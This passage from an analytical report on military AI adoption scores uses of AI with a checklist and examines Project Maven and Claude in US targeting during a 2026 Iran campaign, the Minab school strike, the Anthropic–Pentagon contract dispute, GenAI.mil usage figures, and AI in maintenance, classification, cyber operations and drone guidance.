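| Predicting equipment failures | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Cyber operations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Automatic interception of incoming missiles | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Recommending targets and weapons | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
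| Crewed-uncrewed teaming with fighters | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Autonomous weapons used to attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Battle-management software | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Units built around autonomous drones | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Replacing crewed helicopters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Differences of one point mean little, because another analyst could reasonably score many of these cells differently. The forecast is based on the gap between the uses that score 8 or more and those that score 4 or less. Target recommendation falls between these two groups. Headquarters already choose targets and have plenty of data, but the software changes what staff officers do, and people must still judge which targets are worth striking.

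Scores also depend on the force. An army with no drone pilots would have to create drone units before it could use terminal guidance. It would score 1 for task and 0 for doctrine and units, which lowers the total from 9 to 6.

### What Steckler's eight barriers add

In an August 2026 paper, Steckler identifies eight barriers to American military AI, drawing on interviews and his service as an Army aviation officer. The checklist covers about half of them.

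| Barrier | Meaning | Covered by the checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Research that must succeed before a system works | Partly, under data |
| Cultural inertia | Resistance to change among people in the force | Yes, under task and careers |
| Bureaucratic processes | Procedures for funding and buying | No |
| Political obstacles | Resistance from lawmakers, companies or the public | No |
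| Industrial challenges | Factories, workers and money for mass production | Partly, under cost |
| Testing and evaluation | Trials of safety, performance and reliability | No |
| Integration complexities | Training units to use and trust a system | Yes, under doctrine and units |
| Oversight constraints | Human approvals that slow a mission | No |

Bureaucracy slows most purchases, so leaving it out probably affects the predicted adoption dates more than the order. In the Replicator drone programme, for instance, one office managed the aircraft part of the Switchblade attack drone and another managed its munition. The effects of politics are less predictable. Thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven in 2018, and Google decided not to renew its contract, so a use that scored 9 lost a leading contractor for reasons unrelated to how well it suited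 the Pentagon.

Leaving out testing and oversight is a bigger problem. Weapons and aircraft face more of both than office software does, and that difference alone could produce much of the predicted order. The US Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012, and it flew a year later. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, after years of further development and safety assessments. That work can explain the delay without any obstruction by pilots. If autonomous Black Hawks are also late, an analyst should find out whether they are waiting for test results or for a unit willing to take them.

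Oversight can slow the use of a system even after units have it. Pilots told Steckler that clearance to fire took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. An autonomous aircraft waiting for the same approvals would lose much of its speed advantage.

It seems better to keep the checklist to five questions and look for the four missing barriers when a prediction fails. Adding a question for each barrier would make nine, and with only thirteen uses to compare, nine questions could be adjusted to fit almost any result.

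### The rival explanation: some uses are just easier

The uses that spread quickly may do so because they are easier to build or consist only of software. Steckler gives good grounds for this view. He argues that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale than drones and cheaper to test, and that a force must solve the technical problems before the other barriers matter.

The checklist can't rule this out, because its questions on cost and data partly measure technical ease. Without them, the three organizational questions give a score out of 6. The seven uses at the top of the table then score 5 or 6, and those at the bottom still score 1 or 2. Organizational fit and technical ease therefore mostly predict the same order. If office software spreads before autonomous helicopters, that will not show which explanation is right. Several other comparisons are more informative:

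- Terminal guidance involves hardware in a dangerous environment, but it suits a force that already has drone pilots. If being software is what matters, it should spread later than office tools and battle-management software. If fit matters, it should spread early.
- Target recommendation and fighter teaming both score 4 out of 6 on the organizational questions. Fit alone gives no reason for a large gap between them. If forces adopt the targeting software many years earlier, technical ease is the better explanation of that gap.
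- Battle-management software fits badly despite being software. Its late arrival would count against the idea that software always spreads fast, but it is also hard to build. A cleaner test is to give a headquarters one language model for two jobs, drafting routine reports and writing the plans that its staff officers now write. If the model does both well and the headquarters uses it only for reports, fit is the likelier reason.
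- Autonomous Black Hawks may soon be reliable enough to fly without crews. If the Army gives up the crews once the aircraft pass their safety tests, fit will have mattered less than the checklist assumes. If it keeps using the software only to assist pilots, fit will look more important.

Even these cases will not completely separate the two explanations, because technical ease depends partly on organization. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, which supplies AI to US Army programmes, said the Army's data were unlabelled and "spread out all over the place". A model trained on such data may perform badly, which an engineer would call a technical failure even though the cause is how the Army keeps its records.

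### Scoring after the fact

Anyone who scores Project Maven in 2026 knows that the Pentagon eventually adopted it, which can bias the score. Using only documents from 2017 reduces this bias, but the analyst still chooses which documents to trust. In December 2017, Allen reported that Maven's tools were "getting strong praise" from intelligence users, while special operators in Somalia disconnected the software. Hindsight also affects the score of 8 for intercepting missiles, which is not a prediction because some air defences have worked automatically for decades.

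Some precautions would make the scores harder to bias. Two people can score each use independently, using the same written definitions, and at least one should not know the outcome. They should include failures such as the SWORDS robot as well as famous successes. They also need to describe each use precisely at the start. Otherwise, if "AI for targeting" spreads slowly, a defender of the checklist could say that the term had only meant image recognition.

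The date of each score matters as much, because reform can change the score. An army that creates drone units raises its score for terminal guidance from 6 to 9. An analyst who scores the army after the reform will see a good fit and quick adoption, and may miss the years the army spent creating the units.

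## Intelligence analysis and targeting

On the checklist, finding objects in drone video scored 9 and recommending targets scored 6. Both should therefore have become routine before any use of AI that needs new units, and the video software should have come first. The American armed forces now use one program, the Maven Smart System, for both. They relied on it heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 air campaign against Iran.

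### Maven from 2017 to 2026

The data company Palantir became Project Maven's main contractor after Google left in 2018. The fullest public account of what followed is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Project Maven still develops image-recognition models, and the Maven Smart System displays their results on a map, adds intelligence from other sources and lets staff plan strikes on the same screen.

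The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, tested the platform in exercises in 2023 and 2024. Its targeting cell of about 20 people matched a famously efficient cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to classified networks. By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users. Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months, which would make it about 80,000 by May 2026.

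In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a formally approved purchase with a place in the Pentagon's budget. By September every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region such as the Middle East) was using it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

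This looks like adoption and not just fielding, at least in the higher headquarters. Part of the definition is that units keep using a system after the manufacturer's engineers have left, which is hard to apply here because the Pentagon licenses the system from a company that stays involved.

The order of adoption fits the prediction, but the pace does not follow the scores closely. The video software took about five years to prove useful. The targeting software then spread from Ukraine to every combatant command in about four, despite its lower score. Organizational fit alone doesn't explain that speed. The targeting software could also use networks, data and contracts already secured for the video project, and two wars gave commanders a reason to want it.

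### What the software speeds up

An attack usually goes through eight steps. The table below combines CSIS's description of them with the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

| Step | What Maven does | What people and existing offices still do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Marks possible targets in drone video and satellite images | Intelligence units run the drones and satellites |
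| Identify | Shows the marked object beside radar data, intercepted signals and documents | Analysts confirm or reject the label |
| Prioritize | Lists targets by type and ranks them by importance | Commanders set the priorities |
| Match to a weapon | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike | Planners choose one |
| Check legally | No publicly described function | Military lawyers advise the commander |
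| Approve | Puts the relevant information on one screen | A commander or authorized officer decides |
| Strike | Sends the order | Aircrews, ships and missile units attack |
| Assess | Collects video and damage reports, and can produce a new target list | Analysts judge the damage |

Much of the time saved is in gathering information. Drew Cukor, who led Maven at the start, recalled that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. By 2024 the version of Maven at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Staff could use Claude to query this material in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Katrina Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of separate detections.

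Identifying objects still requires human analysts because image recognition makes many mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then.

The legal check and the approval seem to have changed least. The lawyers and commanders responsible for them kept the jobs they had before Maven, although it is unclear how carefully they can review each target at this speed. Analysts and planners also kept their jobs and got better tools for them. That continuity is a large part of why the software fits into the existing process. It also means that speeding up the early steps sends more targets to the people responsible for the later ones.

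### Targets processed and targets struck

The best-known figures for Maven's speed come from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's image-recognition models. Steckler reports the official's estimates that staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before AI, 1,000 with image recognition and 5,000 after Claude was added. These are estimates of how many targets staff could handle, not counts of attacks.

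More than 100 aircraft struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to a Pentagon briefing summarized in Pulse's *Pentagon Details Scope of Operation Epic Fury*. It is less clear how many of those targets AI software proposed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said "hundreds". American intelligence had probably known about many of the fixed sites for years, so the software may have ranked more targets than it discovered.

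Reports also disagree on whether the 38-day campaign's total of 13,000 counts targets or strikes. Kane and Chaudhry write of 13,000 strikes and cite Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That article uses the word "airstrikes", but it quotes Stanley as saying "13,000 targets in 38 days". LatestLY reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already said on 8 April that American forces "struck more than 13,000 targets". The figure therefore counts targets, and the number of bombs and missiles was probably higher, since one target can take several.

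Hitting 13,000 targets over 38 days works out to an average of about 340 a day. If staff could really process 5,000 a day, they could have prepared the whole campaign in less than three days. After the opening attack, something other than target processing must have limited the pace, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting. Stanley said in September that the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock.

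Fast processing probably mattered most for the more than 4,000 targets that Caine called dynamic, meaning they emerged during the fighting. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose 89 percent from one month to the next during the campaign.

### Israel's systems in Gaza

Israel used AI to produce targets in large numbers before the United States did. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* gives a figure of about 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, made the comparison, so like the American figures it comes from inside the organization that uses the software.

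The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack. The military gave it to intelligence staff whose job was already to produce targets. It had set up a division for that purpose in 2019, four years before the war in Gaza. This case therefore supports the prediction, though the military did some reorganizing before the system spread rapidly.

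The main dispute concerns Lavender, the software that scores individuals. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers often approved its choices with little checking. The military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Settling the dispute would require the military's own records, because its rules don't show what officers did in practice and the magazine's sources saw only parts of the war.

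### A new way of fighting or a faster old one

Steckler argues that faster targeting in Iran brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting. He compares the campaign to Vietnam, where the United States flew hundreds of thousands of attack sorties, but the sortie count proved a poor measure of success. He also suggests that targeting may be easier to automate than the other parts of military operations that would have to change.

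A lack of strategic success is weak evidence that a force has not innovated. Germany's armoured offensives early in the Second World War were a major innovation, but Germany still lost the war. Steckler's other point is stronger, because American forces in Iran were still bombing from the air under the same commands and with much the same division of labour.

People who see a larger change usually stress speed and scale. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that carrying out the attack in that way would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the campaign's commander, spoke of "lethal effects in entirely new ways".

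Earlier wars weaken the claim about scale. According to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, the United States flew around 1,300 offensive sorties on the first day of serious fighting in both 1991 and 2003. The United States and Israel together probably flew more on 28 February 2026, with much smaller deployed forces. Sorties are not targets, but the comparison suggests that the United States could already open a war with an attack of roughly this size if it sent enough people and aircraft. An international relations scholar at Georgia Tech adds that the software works only because of decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled staff.

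Stanley makes a better case for innovation. He says the most successful organizations have changed how they operate rather than just automating what they did before. Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked, and he thinks this requires them to rethink how they make decisions. Reorganizing commands around that speed, or cutting targeting cells from thousands of people to a few dozen, would be a significant change in how the force organizes. The 18th Airborne Corps exercises suggest such cuts are possible. But a command could instead keep its staff and process more targets, which would only speed up the old practice.

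The Pentagon's wider plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, would be a clearer innovation. It aims to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform in its 2027 budget. Yet an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the plan and that the services were duplicating each other's work. The targeting tools spread while the larger system remained incomplete, which is consistent with the prediction, since battle-management software scored only 2 on the checklist.

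### The Minab school strike

On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American missile attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. United Nations investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

Public evidence points most clearly to old records. Central Command got its coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency records, which still treated the school building as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall had separated the two for about a decade, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which draws on earlier New York Times reporting. The New York Times (2026) explained that intelligence officers are supposed to check older entries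 against newer images or data. An analyst had noted changes at the site years before. Investigators found two central failures, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The analyst's note was missed, and computer systems did not share information.

Accounts of AI's role conflict. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed humans. Crust News, an outlet strongly critical of the administration, says Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished findings cite flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI. "Overreliance" might mean that software recommended the school as a target, or that staff expected software to catch an error that an analyst would once have looked for, but AI would not be the sole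 cause in either case.

The investigation has moved slowly. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress said an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April and the command had held it since. In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff not to expect the report's release before the 3 November elections. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

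The case matters for adoption even if AI had little to do with the strike. A targeting system that fits existing offices also depends on their databases, and faster processing leaves less time to find an old error in them unless more people check. Better-connected software could also help by showing an analyst's forgotten note to the people planning an attack, but someone must still investigate it. WYSU (2026) reported that before the war Hegseth had sharply cut the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

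### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated it, the Pentagon wanted to remove those restrictions and allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires defence contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

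The Pentagon says it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. Its preferred wording would leave limits on use to the law rather than the company. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits that the Pentagon had previously accepted, and it challenged the label in court.

Anthropic and the Pentagon have each won a ruling over the supply chain risk label. In August a federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still allowed the Pentagon to drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label in a separate case, with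 one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Central Command used Claude in Iran during this dispute, partly because it was hard to replace. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and said that fitting a new model into classified systems takes a lot of work. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

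The new models did not enter Maven as soon as they were authorized, and CSIS found it unclear which, if any, would become available there. Stanley said in September that approval to test and operate software on the department's networks was still a serious bottleneck and that the full process could take 18 months, although the Pentagon's own strategy calls for new models within 30 days of their release. Another model may already have been in use alongside Claude, however. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* describes a June court filing that tied a model from Musk's company xAI to the campaign. The filing is hard to reconcile with accounts that Claude was the only language model in Maven during the war.

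Maven has run into trouble with two major AI suppliers, Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026. Both times the Pentagon turned to other companies, and the number of users kept growing. A supplier's refusal therefore seems more likely to change who provides a system than to stop its adoption, as long as competitors have a comparable product and the Pentagon has time to install it. The Pentagon had little time in February 2026. If Claude had become unavailable on the day the dispute broke out, Central Command might have started the war with Maven's image recognition but no language model.

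## Office work, software, maintenance and cyber operations

The uses of AI that most resemble civilian ones scored highest on the checklist. Writing and checking software scored 10, searching and drafting documents 9, and maintenance forecasting and cyber operations 8 each. All four should therefore spread at least as easily as target recommendation, which scored 6 and was in use at every American combatant command by September 2026. Office tools have spread very fast. Bad data has hampered maintenance forecasting, and secrecy makes it hard to judge how far AI has spread in cyber operations.

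### The launch of GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025 a message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on Pentagon computers. It advertised GenAI.mil, a portal where military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial language models for unclassified work. A senior Army official recalled in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* that some staff wondered whether they had been hacked. Hegseth ordered everyone in the department to work the models into their routines "immediately", although the Pentagon had not yet released formal training.

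The Pentagon's generative AI portal opened with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived in August 2026, while a contract dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out. Users can also build agents, which on this portal are versions of the software customized for a particular task.

Most of the early uses were administrative, such as emails, performance reviews and award nominations. People already had to do this work and seldom enjoyed it. An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop that he had drafted his company's standard procedures with the software and that it covered points he had not considered. A reservist who used it for 60-day training plans found the results acceptable but generic and lacking the Army's doctrinal terms. Sweeney (2025) writes in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* that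 the US Air Force cut support staff after the 1991 Gulf War and left service members to do more of their own paperwork. The Pentagon then lost roughly 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025, as Steckler notes. Many offices therefore needed help and were also under orders to use the software.

GenAI.mil passed a million users within two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Kelley's (2026) *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* puts the number at almost 1.7 million by early July 2026. The Air Force had opened an earlier chatbot, NIPRGPT, to staff in June 2024, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it by the time it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Officials therefore use too low a baseline when they compare GenAI.mil's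 total with the 80,000 people who they say used generative AI at the Pentagon before. If the GenAI.mil and NIPRGPT counts both include everyone who ever tried the tool, the number of users grew about two and a half times, not the twentyfold that the officials' baseline implies.

### Trying it, using it often and working differently

In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior research official at the Pentagon, said that 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil. He said about half a million were "power users", who seem to use generative AI "pretty much every day" in their jobs. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) gives no minimum number of days or prompts that would define a power user, so outsiders can't check the count.

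According to Mazol's figures, 57 percent of personnel had tried the portal and about 17 percent used it nearly every day. The General Services Administration, a civilian agency that manages federal property and purchasing, defined its usage categories more clearly when it evaluated its own chatbot. It found that 24 percent of its employees had tried the tool, 9 percent had used it weekly and 2 percent used it at least daily. The Pentagon's rates look much higher, though Hegseth's order and Mazol's loose definition could each explain part of the gap.

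Other official figures are hard to believe. In June the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) repeated this as 1.5 million daily users. But by May the portal had handled only 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). At one prompt per user per day, it would have reached that total in 44 days, and it had been open for more than five months. The average was two or three prompts per user per week, and the typical user probably sent fewer, because some people used it daily.

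Mazol gave the total as 1.7 million, but that same week another official claimed more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). One official may have had an old figure, or they may have counted different things, such as people and log-ins.

Whether GenAI.mil counts as adopted depends on who was meant to use it. Hegseth's order covered everyone, but only about one person in six used GenAI.mil regularly after nine months. Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon research official, expects that some people, such as the department's many mechanics, will never need it. Half a million regular users might be a large share of the people who work at desks. Training lagged in either case, with 50,000 people signed up by June and a waiting list.

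There is less evidence that offices have changed how they work. Employees built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, Glassman said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). By late May the portal had recorded 870,000 agent sessions, fewer than nine per agent, which suggests that people built many agents as experiments and then stopped using them. The Pentagon has set up a task force to put technical experts into operational units and streamline their procedures. The task force has worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and others (Collins, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, 2026). In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department was still looking at how to fit agents into its work.

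Computing capacity may limit further adoption. Stanley said it "scares" him that AI is going into everything, because neither the Pentagon nor industry has enough capacity. The Pentagon has requested close to $30 billion for 2027 to build AI supercomputers and modernize its computing. That money would serve many uses besides office work, but software that costs little per user can still be expensive to provide to the whole force.

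### Time saved and quality gained

Michael's favourite example is an annual report to Congress that would take 200 staff hours and that AI can draft in five. He offered it as the kind of thing employees were telling him, not as the result of a trial. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to federal audit data cited by Fortune (2026). Even if every one of the 1,400 took 200 hours and AI saved 195 of them, the total saving would be 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 130 full-time employees in a workforce of 3 million. Large savings would therefore have to come from small, common tasks.

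Glassman told a similar story about a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and, by its own assessment, produced its best one in five years. The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2026) claimed that the portal had cut many tasks "from months to days" but gave no measurements. The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* mentions productivity gains of up to 17 percent, but describes them as potential.

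None of the officials' claims rests on a published comparison of the same work done with and without AI. Glassman doubts that there will be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compares measuring them to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with word processors. He is probably right about the whole department, but a single task is much easier to measure. The Pentagon could give the tool to some offices a few months before others, compare how long both groups take to write reports, and ask reviewers to grade the reports without knowing which offices had used AI.

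Such a trial would also catch errors. At the launch, a defence official told DefenseScoop that Gemini drew on stored web pages by default, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could switch this off, but few knew the setting existed.

### Rules for AI-assisted software

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), it encourages the services and defence agencies to use AI to write code, connect systems and improve security. Staff may not put non-public code into AI tools that the Pentagon has not approved.

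Developers remain "fully accountable" for code that AI generates or changes, and must treat it as "unverified input". The code must pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by a person. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, so that someone can trace a fault later.

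The instruction relies on reviews that software teams already do, which supports the claim in the checklist that this use needs no new units. But it may create a backlog, because programmers with AI can produce code much faster, while reviewers still have to look for subtle bugs, security holes and copyright problems in all of it. Without more reviewers, a team would have to let code wait or check it less carefully. Faster targeting software puts similar pressure on the lawyers and commanders who approve strikes.

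The instruction permits the use of AI but doesn't show how much military code AI now writes. A fair test of whether the reviews work would be to compare, after a year or so, the number of serious defects found in AI-assisted programs with the number found in other programs of similar size.

### The classification pilot

In early October 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools for classification, which restricts access to information whose release could harm national security (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). He allowed six months for a first, small-scale deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which the Air Force developed.

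Under the existing process, hundreds of officials have the authority to decide that new information needs protection, and they record their decisions with outdated programs. The Air Force has described high error rates and frequent over-classification, and the Pentagon has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages.

The Secretary of the Air Force is in charge of the pilot, but it is less clear who is responsible for individual decisions. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which designated officials have always made. That phrase could mean a searchable record of those officials' decisions, in which case they would plainly remain responsible. It could also mean software that makes the decisions itself, and the Pentagon would then have to decide who is responsible if the software releases a secret by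 mistake.

A searchable record resembles the GAMECHANGER policy search tool, which the Pentagon moved into GenAI.mil in June. Software that makes classification decisions would need good examples to learn from, and if the Pentagon trained it on past decisions, it might learn to over-classify as people have. These decisions also involve what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment, because someone has to weigh the harm of a leak against the harm of keeping allies uninformed.

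Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at CNAS, thinks automation could help with mislabelled documents and says most information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also sees a risk that automation could lead to mistakes being made faster. An enemy might work out a secret by combining several released documents that each looked harmless.

### Maintenance and logistics

A program that predicts equipment failures needs records of how machines behaved before they broke down. Suppose an army wants to replace helicopter gearboxes shortly before they fail. Its developers need vibration or temperature readings from many gearboxes, the dates when some of them failed, and notes on what was wrong. If the readings and repair notes are in separate databases and nobody has matched them, the developers have little data to train the program on.

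That was roughly the US Army's position in 2024, when the manager of Project Linchpin complained that its data was scattered and unlabelled. The US Navy has a worse problem, because it captures only "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produce, according to the chief technology officer of the surface fleet's AI task force. In August 2026 Steckler still cited both remarks as evidence that the American armed forces were far from making good use of their data.

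The Army can fix its problem by labelling enough data by hand, as Project Maven showed. The Navy's ships never saved the readings it would need to label, so it would first have to store more data and then wait for enough parts to wear out, which could take years for equipment that rarely fails.

This exposes a weakness in the checklist. Maintenance forecasting lost only one point for its data and still scored 8, because adding up the points lets a good fit with mechanics' jobs make up for missing records, which it cannot do in practice. The checklist would work better if a use had to have adequate data before an analyst scored it, just as the technology already has to work.

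GenAI.mil largely avoided this obstacle. Companies had already trained its models on other data, and employees uploaded the documents they needed, 6.9 million of them by May. The portal's fast growth is therefore weaker evidence of organizational fit than it first appears. AI suits mechanics' jobs about as well as clerks' jobs, so clerks probably adopted it faster mostly because a finished commercial product was available.

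Some logistics tasks need no large archive either. Sweeney describes four fighters protecting an important aircraft when their refuelling plane moves to an unplanned location. At least two fighters must stay on guard while the others refuel, so someone has to recalculate how much fuel each pair needs before it leaves, using known distances and rates of fuel use. The arithmetic is simple, but a busy pilot may use a rule of thumb instead. Software can do the calculation at once. Forces should be able to adopt tools like this sooner than tools that forecast failures.

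### The delayed warship update

Software that is ready to install can still go unused, as when the captain of a US warship postponed an AI-based update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis. The story comes from one defence official who works on AI, and the public account omits what the software did and whether the ship installed it later. Steckler argues that the captain had little reason to trust the system because doctrine and training were lacking.

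The captain's caution looks reasonable, because a fault in a warship's software could endanger everyone aboard, whereas an office worker can delete a bad draft from GenAI.mil. Sweeney recommends introducing new tools where mistakes do little harm, and says, for example, that nobody should first try a fuel-planning program on a flight across an ocean. By the same reasoning, the time to install the update was before the ship sailed, early enough for the crew to practice with it and learn its limits.

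The difference also comes from who decides whether to use a tool. When the office portal launched, one senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that he would not use it without specific instructions, but hundreds of thousands of others still tried it. On a ship, one captain who had doubts about the update kept it from the whole crew. A use that needs a commander's consent can therefore spread slowly even if most of the commander's subordinates would welcome it.

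### Military cyber operations

Military cyber units defend their own networks and break into enemy ones. The United States has had a Cyber Command since 2010, so it can use AI for this work without first creating a new organization. Its specialists already read code, search for intruders and study hostile software, and AI can speed up all of this without threatening anyone's path to promotion. Civilian security firms need similar tools, which spreads the cost of developing them.

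Cyber operations lose a point for data because attackers change their methods, which makes past intrusions an imperfect guide to future ones. They lose another for doctrine. A program that points out a flaw to a human defender fits present procedures, but an agent that attacks a foreign network by itself could spread to systems its commander did not mean to affect. Someone would have to decide in advance what it may do without asking permission. Defensive uses should therefore become routine before offensive ones.

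Cyber units also do much of their work on classified networks. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon would put the most advanced commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks, but approval for such systems can be slow, so even units with the right people and tasks could have to wait for the software.

Outsiders will struggle to check how widely cyber forces use AI, because a force that disclosed its methods would help enemies close the gaps it exploits and avoid its defences. Public cases are also a biased sample, since officials choose which successes to announce and victims report only the intrusions they notice. Budgets, job advertisements and training courses can show that a cyber force is preparing to use AI, but not that most of its teams use it every week. The score of 8 is therefore a forecast that public evidence may never confirm or refute, and it should carry little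 weight in judging the checklist.

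## AI guidance on cheap drones, and how war speeds adoption

For a force that already has drone pilots, terminal guidance scored as high on the checklist as office software, so it should have spread early even though it has to work on a small aircraft under attack. The war in Ukraine is the best test of this. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of uncrewed systems a year, mostly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera.

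### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link, which both armies jam by broadcasting strong signals on the same frequencies. Russian troops place portable jammers around valuable equipment, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). Each jammer has a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot tends to lose the drone just before it hits. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even over a good link, the video may arrive two or three seconds late, which makes a moving truck hard to hit.

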